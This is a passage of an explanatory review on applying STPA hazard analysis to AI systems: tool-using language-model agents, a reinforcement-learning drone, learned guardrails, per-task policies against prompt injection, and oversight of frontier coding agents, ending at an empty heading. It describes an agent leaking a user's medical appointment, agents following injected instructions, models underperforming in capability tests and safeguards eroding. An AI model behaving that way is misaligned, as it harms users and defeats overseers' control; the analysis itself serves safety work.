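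The automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, missing UCA types and unverified standards. They can detect a constraint that uses the word "adequate", but not a well-written UCA that is false or a context that nobody considered.

The models were more consistent with themselves than with one another. In three runs on the program's own description, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 slots each time, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 with a standard deviation of 17. Lists of equal length can still differ in content, and comparing content is difficult because models describe the same danger in different words. Tetteh and colleagues first compared entries by their labels, which made lists with different names for the same controllers appear to disagree completely. They then matched entries by the words they shared. A second program, which compared meanings, raised the share of losses,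 hazards, UCAs and constraints that matched by another 43 to 61 percentage points. Any figure for agreement between analysts, whether people or models, depends on which entries are counted as the same.

Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that practising safety engineers have not independently scored the program's analyses, so it is unknown how many of the 183 UCAs in the longest lists an expert would keep, or how many they would add. They recommend that a qualified person review every analysis. At two minutes per UCA, reading a list of 183 would take about six hours, not including time to look for missing UCAs.

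## How are forbidden actions derived when the controller is a learned system?

The engineers who program a brake computer choose which facts about the aircraft it stores and how those facts affect its commands. A learned system acquires both through training, so its process model and control algorithm are spread across millions or billions of parameters. An analyst can still list losses and hazards in the usual way, but it is harder to decide what counts as one control action and to describe contexts that a separate program could check.

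These problems are smallest for a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools such as an email service or a database. An analyst can treat each tool call as a control action because it is a discrete command with a name and arguments, and software outside the model can intercept it before it runs.

### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can read the calendar with `list_events`, change an event with `update_event`, and send a message with `send_email`. In the paper's example, a user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues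 about the change and discloses the appointment, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works as designed.

Doshi and colleagues derive the losses from stakeholders' values in the usual way, counting people who are affected by the agent but never use it. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss:

| Stakeholder | Value | Loss | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Private information leaks | REQ1: Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user authorises it |
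| Other attendees | Timely communication | News of a change arrives late | REQ2: Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies the other attendees |

A program cannot enforce either requirement yet, because "private", "essential" and "promptly" need interpretation. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine them into specifications about data and tool calls:

- **SPEC1:** The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private. Users may confirm privacy labels. No `send_email` call may include data that is private to its recipient.
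- **SPEC2:** Directly after each `update_event` call, the agent must make one `send_email` call to every attendee.

SPEC1 restricts where information may flow, whatever route it takes, and SPEC2 restricts the order of calls. An agent needs both kinds of rule. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that enforces the order of calls. It can stop an agent from deploying software before a person approves it, or from using one approval twice, but it cannot stop a permitted call that has a password in its arguments.

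Four tiers of enforcement put the specifications into effect:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Forbids a flow of data or a sequence of calls | Private data must not reach `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires one | Each attendee must get an email after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits one without asking the user | The first email to each attendee after an update |
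| Confirmation | Leaves the decision to the user | Including private information in an email |

The blocklist and mustlist roughly match Thomas's functions HP and HNP, which mark the contexts where giving or withholding a command is hazardous. The other two tiers determine how often the agent interrupts the user. People who get too many confirmation requests start approving them out of habit, so Doshi and colleagues want to reserve the requests for decisions that could cause a loss.

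Like a guard in Event-B, an enforcer can block a call but cannot make one happen. If the model moves the meeting and then stops without sending the notification email, the enforcer has no further call to intercept. The enforcer would have to send the email itself, or the developers could combine the update and the notification in a single tool.

### A table for `send_email`

This version of STPA derives behaviours from losses without a control structure or a table of unsafe control actions (UCAs). An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), uses both. It assigns each constraint to at least one controller, which may be an automated safeguard or a human supervisor.

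The shortcut saves work, but it makes the user's part in the accident easier to miss. The user is also a controller, and approved a new meeting time in reply to a question that did not mention the email. A control structure would show the approval as a control action and the question as the feedback it was based on. An analyst would then have reason to ask whether the user had seen enough to approve the message.

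A UCA table also helps test the specifications. The illustrative table below does not come from Doshi and colleagues. It uses two hazards: a message contains details that its recipient is not entitled to know (H-1), and an attendee's information about an event differs from the calendar (H-2).

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Controller constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not email an attendee when it has changed the time of an event | H-2 | It must email every attendee when it has changed the time |
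| Given | The agent emails details of an event to somebody who is not attending it | H-1 | It must not email those details to non-attendees |
| Too early | The agent announces a change that the calendar has not yet accepted | H-2 | It must not announce a change before the calendar accepts it |
| Too late | The agent emails an attendee more than TBD minutes after a change | H-2 | It must email attendees within TBD minutes |
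| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because an email is a single command | | |

The entry for early emails shows a gap in SPEC2, which requires an email after every `update_event` call, even one that fails. If the calendar rejects the change, an agent that obeys SPEC2 must still email Bob and may give him the wrong time. The entry for late emails shows another gap, because "directly after" sets an order but no deadline. The agent could wait until the next day as long as it called no other tool in between.

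The duty to notify can also conflict with the duty to keep information private. If the agent removes Bob from a meeting, he needs to know, but he is no longer an attendee, so the agent must now keep the meeting's details from him. The original example contains a less obvious conflict. The agent moved the meeting because of the medical appointment, so the new time is arguably information derived from the appointment. Read literally, SPEC1 then forbids the agent from telling Bob the new time, while SPEC2 requires the agent to email him.

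Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that would block `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`. This would conflict with SPEC2 after almost every change, since the agent has to read the calendar to find a scheduling clash. They also suggest looser policies, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, using approved templates, or asking the user.

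If the agent asks only after moving the meeting, and the user does not reply, Bob will turn up at noon. Developers could avoid this by forbidding `update_event` until the agent has a notification it is allowed to send. Colley and Butler used the same approach for the washing machine, making a locked door a condition for filling the drum.

### Labels and a bounded check

To apply SPEC1, an enforcer has to know which data are private. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. The maintainers' blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that a tool's description can include four optional hints about its behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Programs must treat these hints as untrusted unless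 the tool comes from a trusted server, because a tool described as read-only could still delete the user's files.

Doshi and colleagues would require each server to label what its tools can do, how confidential the data are, and whether anybody has verified the output. An enforcer could then keep "private" data away from any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user about data marked "unsure". SPEC1 needs finer labels that record who may see the data, because Bob may know about his own meeting. Doshi and colleagues plan to add labels for identity and scope.

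In March 2026, labels for trust and sensitivity were still a joint draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI. The Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which must be enforced, and would put contracts elsewhere in the system. They also point out that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can send messages out, because the model may follow instructions hidden in the text. The calendar agent meets all three conditions if outsiders can send it invitations. An analyst should therefore include the other available tools in the context of a UCA.

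Doshi and colleagues checked their rules by modelling the labelled protocol in Alloy, a language based on first-order logic. The model represents tools, messages, labels and steps, and defines a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but none after the rules and steps such as user confirmation were added. Useful sequences were still possible, such as rescheduling an event and emailing the participants.

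The result depends on correct labels and covers only sequences within the length limit. The Alloy model also describes how tools should behave rather than how a real email service behaves. Doshi and colleagues left for future work the program that would intercept real tool calls.

### A drone with no written process model

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, and training adjusts it to maximise reward over time. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. On a drone, those actions may be small adjustments made many times a second. A person could recognise few of them as dangerous, and no analyst could work through every combination of observation and action.

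Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, change the procedure to deal with this:

1. Define the losses, hazards and system-level constraints as usual.
2. Divide the mission into subtasks instead of drawing a control structure. The analyst uses the phases of the mission, groups of states in which the network is active in similar ways, and expert judgement.
3. Train the policy on the whole mission, then test it on each subtask separately.
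4. Write UCAs for each subtask.
5. Find loss scenarios by experiment. The analyst disturbs the sensors, the motors or the weather and studies the flights that go wrong.
6. Turn the findings into limits on where the drone may operate and into changes to its training.
7. Retrain the policy and repeat the analysis from the second step.

An analyst can ask why a brake computer's stored values indicated that the aircraft was airborne, but the drone's network has no labelled value to inspect. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore use the experiments to look for statistical links between conditions and failures, and they acknowledge that these links give only a limited understanding of causes.

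Their test case is a simulated four-rotor drone that delivers a package through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They trained the policy for 20 million steps, divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. They wrote four UCAs for it:

- **UCA-1:** The policy does not avoid a critical obstacle as the drone approaches.
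- **UCA-2:** It takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle.
- **UCA-3:** It acts too late to avoid the obstacle safely.
- **UCA-4:** It does not act strongly enough to keep a safe distance.

"Obstacle avoidance" is a name people use for a stretch of flying, not a command the policy can give. Inverting UCA-4 therefore gives only an outcome-level rule, that the policy must act strongly enough to keep a safe distance. An engineer can check a whole flight against this rule by measuring how close the drone came to a tree, but can't check a single motor command. These UCAs are thus more useful as pass criteria for tests than as instructions to a controller.

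Senczyszyn and colleagues then tested the policy with a single tree and increasing wind:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

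Their own list of hazards contradicts this, because even in still air the drone came closer to the tree than the minimum separation (hazard H-1). Those flights count as successes only because the drone did not crash. The sample is also small, and twenty flights without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

As a remedy, they added stages of training in increasing wind and changed the reward to penalise flying too close. The penalty they had used to score the subtask shows how this can work. If d is the distance to the obstacle and D is the minimum separation, it is:

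−5 × (D − d) ÷ D

The drone loses 3 points if it flies 0.1 metres from a tree when the minimum distance is 0.25 metres. A penalty like this discourages an action but does not forbid it, because a policy that maximises total reward may still take a shorter route if doing so gains more than the penalty removes. Engineers therefore have to test the retrained policy to see whether it keeps the drone far enough away. Senczyszyn and colleagues retrained their policy but did not publish the results.

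A separate supervisor could override the learned policy. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes a safety supervisor for robots at Amazon, with an architecture derived from STPA. The supervisor was still in development in March 2026.

### Learning which actions lead to failure

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict which actions a supervisor should override. The engineers specify only the outcomes to avoid, such as a collision or an overspent budget. The network learns which actions make those outcomes unavoidable through training in a simulator. Backward reachability applies the same logic to an exact model of the system.

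Let ℓ(s) be the margin between a state s and failure, which is negative once the system has failed. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the controller does its best from then on:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over future times t of ℓ(sₜ))

If V(s) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent failure. Q(s, a) is the corresponding value if the controller first takes action a. The guardrail permits an action when Q(s, a) is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. In practice the network receives only a text description of the situation, so it estimates these values without access to the true state.

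In one of the tests, a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart of seven items costing $469.89. It can remove five items before checkout. Pandya and colleagues show what Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, did without a guardrail. The right-hand column below is not in their paper but follows from the prices:

| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
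|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The decisive mistake was removing the $14.47 item. The total fell, so a check on that step alone would have found nothing wrong, but the lowest total the agent could then reach was 99 cents over budget. An analyst could write this UCA by hand as "the agent removes an item when doing so leaves it no way to reach a total of $50 or less." The equivalent condition for a car depends on its position, its heading and every obstacle nearby, which is a good reason to have a network learn it.

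The guardrail, called ReGuard, is a version of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed and the controller can only steer. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with other models that they prompted to keep the car safe:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained controller that knows the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
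| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

On the shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts. Pandya and colleagues first released the paper in October 2025, and current models would probably do better than the ones they tested.

The guardrail fails on almost a fifth of journeys, so it could not protect a real car. Its monitor correctly classified 99% of safe actions but only 56% of those that led to failure, because it overestimated how well the car could recover. An inspector also couldn't read the learned rule. They could get the network's classification of any particular action, but couldn't see the contexts in which that action is forbidden, as they could with a written rule such as "Autobrake must not command braking during a normal takeoff".

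Pandya and colleagues name two further limits. The method needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and each guardrail works for one fixed definition of failure. STPA could help choose that definition. The guardrail would intervene earlier if its margin were measured to a hazard, such as a car passing too close to an obstacle, instead of to the collision.

### When refusing is the dangerous action

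Most guardrails for language models respond to danger by blocking the output. This is often harmless for a chatbot, but a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if its software withholds the steering command. In STPA, this would be an unsafe control action (UCA) of the "withheld" type.

Pandya and colleagues tested this with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a program that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Their version classified steering actions, and its only response to danger was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. The car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail.

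Adding a separate recovery policy to this monitor helped little. The monitor had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and by the time it predicted one, it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard jointly learns when to intervene and what to do next, so it tends to intervene while recovery is still possible.

In another test, ReGuard could only give advice in words to a driver simulated by a language model. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4% for an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% for a driver who responded only to advice that seemed urgent. Because ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, this experiment measured only how well it could persuade the driver.

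Blocking a tool call can also leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. In *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026), the agent writes a structured plan, and a program checks it against the safety rules before the agent calls any tool. If the enforcer later blocks an action, the agent uses the plan to return to a permitted route. Agents using Soteria never violated the specified policies and completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best alternatives. Before the calendar agent moved the meeting, such a check could find that the agent had no permitted way to notify Bob.

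### Agents with open-ended tasks

Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a narrow task. They argue that a general-purpose agent can do so many things that it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for it.

An analyst can treat a general coding agent as a controller, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does, but the agent's actions are hard to define because it may have a tool that runs any command on a computer. "Run a command" then covers both listing the files in a folder and erasing them, and the danger depends on the arguments. Contexts are also hard to define because they include what the user wants. Sending money is correct if the user has asked for a refund, but it is theft if the user has asked for a summary of an inbox.

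*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) examined 80 agent safety and security benchmarks for precise requirements. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents stated verifiable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, while five of the 25 for specialised agents did. A typical verifiable rule forbids an airline agent to cancel a flight that the customer has already taken, whereas "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" is typical of the unverifiable ones. These counts only weakly support Doshi and colleagues, because most of the benchmarks for specialised agents lacked verifiable rules too, and researchers may simply not have tried to write them.

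When developers do have precise rules, ordinary software can enforce most of them. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records, and judged 93 enforceable. Most of the 93 needed a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only five needed rules about information flow or the order of calls, so the calendar agent is an unusually hard example.

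The remaining requirements called for judgement. Under one, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot reliably recognise every way of asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this context, but some customers with a good claim would never type the word.

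They also ran the agents with and without enforcement. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents using GPT-5 and ordinary sets of tools broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 23% of normal tasks. With enforcement the figure was zero by design, since the program rejected every such call. The effect on usefulness is more informative:

| Agent (GPT-5) | Success with rules in the prompt only | Success with enforcement |
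|---|---|---|
| Airline | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 59% | 67% |

The improvement for the airline agent was not statistically significant, but enforcement did not reduce success in any of the three. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped because the agent could see why a call had failed and try something else.

Developers can also make the actions narrower. In the same study, one version of the medical agent had only two generic tools, for reading from and writing to the records system, and it broke rules in 39% of tasks. A version with eight specific tools broke them in 23%, although it completed slightly fewer tasks. Splitting a general command into specific ones gives an analyst distinct actions to write UCAs for. Many developers already restrict their agents in similar ways. Of the 35 participants interviewed for *The Perils of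 Agency* (2026), 15 had introduced predetermined actions, responses or limits on output, and nine controlled which data and tools an agent could use.

STPA can produce more candidate rules than people can review, even for a narrow agent. To write a safety policy for the medical agent, Hong and colleagues used an automated STPA tool with GPT-5, which generated 5,138 candidate requirements. They sampled 4% of them, had a model merge similar ones, and sampled again to get 38. No medical expert took part, so they could have left out a requirement that addressed a serious danger.

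### Rules written for one task at a time

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that a fixed rule for a general-purpose agent must either permit payments, and so allow theft, or forbid them, and so prevent refunds. To avoid this, they have a language model read each user request and write a policy for that task alone. The model does not see emails or web pages while writing the policy, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. The exception is a source to which the user has delegated part of the task, such as a to-do list.

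If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the list of transactions first. It can then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed in last week's records. This context includes what the agent has already done and found out, which a list of permitted tools cannot express.

To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed an attacker had complete control of the agent and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on a set of short tasks and 62% to 85% on longer ones. With a policy, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than without one.

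Unlike STPA, which derives prohibitions from losses, Sapien derives permissions from a task. Its policy will therefore permit harm if the user asks for something harmful, and will be loose if the request is vague. Tiffany and colleagues also point out that Sapien cannot make an agent act. A calendar agent that moved a meeting and then stopped would have made no forbidden call, but Bob would still have the wrong time. Developers could add fixed rules derived from losses, which would apply whatever the user asked for.

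Hong and colleagues had already objected that policies written by a model bring back the unreliability that rules are supposed to remove. Keeping hostile text away from the model answers only part of this objection, because the model can still make mistakes. One Sapien policy blocked a legitimate action because it required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". *Environment Steering* (2026), in which people checked a model's policies by hand, acknowledges that some may still be too strict, too permissive or missing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that a specification can be wrong in meaning, and that blocking single actions may leave the task as a whole unsafe.

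Rules for a single task can therefore make a general-purpose agent much safer, but they do not provide the guarantee that Doshi and colleagues want. On the longer tasks, 15% to 38% of the attacks could still succeed without breaking the policy.

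## What does the method find in organisations that deploy frontier AI models?

Before a company deploys an AI coding agent, someone there decides which files the agent may change, who will check its work and who may switch it off. These decisions are control actions, so an analyst can write unsafe control actions (UCAs) for an engineer, a safety officer or a regulator in the same form as for a brake computer. But outsiders cannot inspect a company's control structure, and some of the most important contexts, such as how capable a model is, are hard to measure.

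### Earlier work on development teams

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University and several colleagues considered whether STPA and failure modes and effects analysis could help people develop machine learning responsibly. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues then tried both methods on text-to-image programs in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They interviewed eight developers and evaluators and held workshops with 15 artists. They found social and ethical hazards with each method, although engineers had designed neither for that purpose.

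Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, turned this experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They drew system boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. One of their three cases was a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program is in effect a controller. A manager's policy can therefore change the source of a UCA.

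PHASE includes a type of UCA that arises from poor coordination, such as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements. That example describes a cause without specifying a command. A proper UCA would be "the responsible-AI analyst does not give the product manager safety requirements before launch". Inverting this UCA gives the analyst a duty and a deadline. A launch date that left no time for the work would belong in a loss scenario.

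Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also describe losses that occur because retraining, updates or wider use of a model outpace its safeguards. They call this class of scenario unique to AI, which seems too strong, since the *STPA Handbook* already covers control algorithms that become inadequate as a process changes. But AI models can change much faster than aircraft, and the problem of safeguards falling behind is central to the most detailed study of a frontier AI company so far.

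### Drawing the diagram from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed a generic company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code for the company itself. They had no inside information, so they worked from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and laws in California and the European Union.

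The analysis combined STPA with two other methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) searches an early description of a system for missing or inconsistent responsibilities. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in people's and machines' work can combine to cause harm without any single failure.

For STECA, the researchers reconstructed the control structure in four steps:

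1. They combined the documents into one description of who does what, assuming that the company follows practices universal in the industry.
2. They recorded each relationship as a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel, and marked each entry as stated, implied or absent.
3. They worked out what else must be true for the description to make sense. For example, somebody who decides when to pause a model needs information about how it is behaving.
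4. They compared these requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each one met, violated or unknown. Every "unknown" became something for companies to disclose.

The result has 15 controllers: five AI models that monitor or review the agent, four automated safeguards and six human roles. Between them they have 21 control relationships, including these:

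| Decision | Who makes it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a code change | Human code reviewer | The change, an AI review and test results |
| Authorise or restrict capability levels, training and the scope of deployment | Executive safety officer | Not stated |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | Not stated |
| Pause or restrict a model if confidence in it falls | Not stated | Not stated |
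| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | Not stated | Not stated |

Public documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail, but give much less information about who sets the policies behind them. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the missing information whether anyone is in charge.

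One of the paper's main findings is that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but no one who can reduce it. A table in the paper weakens this claim, because it gives the safety officer power to restrict the scope of deployment as well as authorise it. The narrower gap is that no document names the person who must pause a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

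The table also lists reporting incidents to the regulator as a control action, but doesn't name a controller for it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. A company has no authority over its regulator, so Leveson and Thomas would probably classify the report as feedback, as they do when a pilot declares an emergency. An analyst would then have to ask what the regulator can order after receiving the report, but the table lists no commands for the regulator.

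Public bodies can make this reconstruction easier by describing their algorithms in public registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses such registers with STPA to map the institutions around an algorithm as well as the technology.

### From mismatched safeguards to particular commands

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the structure to three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. They listed six losses and eight hazards, and followed hazard H-4 in most detail:

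| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss L-6 | People lose control over the company's infrastructure or code |
| Hazard H-4 | Safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| Constraint SC-4a | Safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed those capabilities and that autonomy |
| UCA-3.1 | The engineer does not change the model's permissions when they exceed what its task requires |
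| UCA-3.3a | The engineer changes the permissions too late, after the model has finished the task |
| UCA-4.3a | The oversight team stops the model too late, after it has produced harmful outputs |

Two further constraints apply if SC-4a fails. Under SC-4b, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Under SC-4c, if losses have occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the harm. It must not restart the model until somebody has validated the safeguards.

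None of the UCAs covers the decision that creates the mismatch, which is to deploy a model with safeguards too weak for it. In the simplified structure, the oversight team can only stop a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a trusted model. The diagram no longer includes the safety officer who authorises deployment, so nobody can write a UCA for that decision.

Restoring the officer fills the gap. The illustrative UCAs below are not from the study:

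| Type | Unsafe control action | Controller constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The officer authorises deployment when the model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle | The officer must not authorise deployment in that context |
| Withheld | The officer does not restrict a deployed model when its capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle | The officer must restrict it |
| Too late | The officer restricts the model more than TBD hours after the mismatch arises | The officer must restrict it within TBD hours |
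| Wrong duration | The officer lifts the restriction before stronger safeguards are working | The officer must keep it in place until they are |

These rules specify who must make each decision and when. They also show why the company must name a person with the power to pause a deployed model, since a duty to restrict the model is of little use unless someone is responsible for carrying it out.

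The study's links between UCAs and hazards are too loose to guide priorities. It links 18 of its 22 UCAs to H-4. One of these 18 is stopping a model that is working normally, which wastes time but doesn't weaken the safeguards. It would be better to add a new hazard for this case, as Thomas and colleagues did for the needless software rollback.

The study links H-4 to stopping a model too late when it is producing harmful outputs, but not to failing to stop it at all. Neither failure creates the mismatch described in H-4. Both fit better under H-6, the hazard that the agent works faster than the overseers can detect and respond to problems, but the study links H-6 only to actions by the agent.

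### A valid command that comes too late

In UCA-4.3a, the oversight team correctly decides to stop the agent, but by then the harmful output already exists and automated systems may have begun to use it. Carlucci and colleagues trace this to two main kinds of delay. The team may know what to do but have to wait for approval, or the warning may reach the team late. A company could address the approval delay by authorising one person in advance to stop the agent, but this would not help if the warning were late.

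Published figures suggest the problem is realistic. The study cites documents from March and April 2026 in which OpenAI reported that its review of an internal coding session took about 30 minutes, and Anthropic reported that its staff reviewed about 30 summaries a week. Anthropic's agents often worked on tasks for hours or a whole day. If review begins only when a day-long task ends, a harmful change from the first hour could stay in place for most of the day. OpenAI also reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over five months, or nearly seven a day, and somebody had to assess each one.

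As with the train doors in an emergency, the rule that follows from UCA-4.3a has to be a deadline. But the deadline cannot start at the harmful output, because the UCA defines any command after that output as too late. The company needs either an earlier warning sign or a way to stop the output from taking effect. Another of the study's constraints, SC-6b, does this by slowing the agent or holding back its outputs until oversight catches up. This delays the agent's work, so engineers would probably reserve it for changes that are hard to reverse.

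A delay before an action takes effect helps only if somebody knows the action is pending. In an article for the computing association USENIX, Google's engineers describe a 2021 accident in which a program that reduces unused computing quotas received incorrect data about a critical service. The program planned to cut the service's quota below what it needed. It held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a notice about it. The cut then caused a major outage.

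In the 2026 study, the engineer and the oversight team can both stop the agent, and one loss scenario is that each assumes the other will do it. A company could make one of them responsible for stopping the agent while still allowing either to do so.

### Safeguards that weaken gradually

Using FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues found ways for H-4 to arise even when no single decision looks unsafe. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents write more code. Each choice can be sensible, but the same pressure to work faster affects all of them, so several safeguards may weaken together when the company expects each to compensate for the others.

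A new model can create the mismatch immediately if the monitors are still tuned to the old one. STPA can easily express this as a withheld command, in which the safety team does not update the monitors when the company replaces the model. Gradual weakening is harder to express because the fiftieth exception, taken alone, may be no worse than the first. The rule needs a context that tracks how exceptions accumulate, such as the number currently in force.

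Two other patterns can make reviews less independent of the agent. Reviewers often read the agent's explanation before its code, so they may check whether the code does what the agent intended without asking whether the intention was right. The agent's earlier work also gradually becomes part of the code and tests that reviewers use to judge its later work.

These patterns are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them at a real company. FRAM works best when researchers observe how people do their jobs, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the companies intend the work to happen. They also set aside the possibility that an agent deliberately adapts to its safeguards. They acknowledge that another team might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

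### "Capability" and "loss of control" as contexts

A UCA's context should be a true state of the world, such as "the model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle". No sensor measures this state directly, just as none directly measures whether an aircraft has landed. Companies rely on tests, which correspond to the switches on the aircraft's landing gear.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes how such measurements can mislead. A company may underestimate a model because new abilities emerge after testing, or because the model performs below its real ability in the tests. It then deploys the model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. Overestimating a model is also dangerous, because people may rely on it for work it cannot do.

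"Capability" is also too broad to be a single variable, because a model may be excellent at finding security flaws but poor at judging whether a change is safe to deploy. An analyst would need a separate variable for each relevant ability, with levels that correspond to particular safeguards. Some of these levels could come from companies' existing capability thresholds. SC-4a requires safeguards to "match or exceed" the model's capabilities, but the study provides no scale for comparing the two.

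A more practical context would be that the model or its tools have changed since the safety team last tested the safeguards. An auditor could check this by comparing dates, but the dates would not reveal a dangerous ability that the tests had missed.

"Loss of control" is harder to use, partly because people disagree about what it is. Barrett and colleagues describe one view that losing control of an AI system is itself a harm, and a more common view that it is a dangerous state that may lead to harm. In STPA, it would be a loss on the first view and a hazard on the second. The 2026 study uses both views. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time, but it also lists losing control of the company's code as a loss.

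Either classification can work at the top of an analysis, but loss of control makes a poor context for a UCA. A rule that staff must shut down a model when they have lost control of it would apply only when they might be unable to follow it. The context has to be an earlier condition, when the command can still work. For example, staff could be required to suspend an agent if the last practice shutdown failed or took longer than a set limit.

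Barrett and colleagues built a table of causes to help analysts find such weaknesses. They examined each part of the control loop between a person and a system that contains AI. Some causes are organisational. For example, managers may know that they should switch off a system but depend on it too heavily, or they may relax the rules after a lucky period without incidents. The table is a set of prompts, with a placeholder for the analyst to fill in the hazard. They do not claim that it is complete, and they leave detailed analysis of management and regulation for later.

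The worked example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. In one unsafe control action (UCA), the human controller withdraws an inadequate agent too late. In another, the controller "believes the AI agent is safe" and puts it back into use. This wording describes the controller's belief instead of the true context. A better version would be "the controller returns the agent to service when it still misses bomb threats".

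Barrett and colleagues also consider AI systems too advanced for any control structure to contain. They suggest that an analysis might still help by showing designers that they should not build the system. Whether STPA could show this for a superintelligent system remains an open question.

### Could an auditor check the rules?

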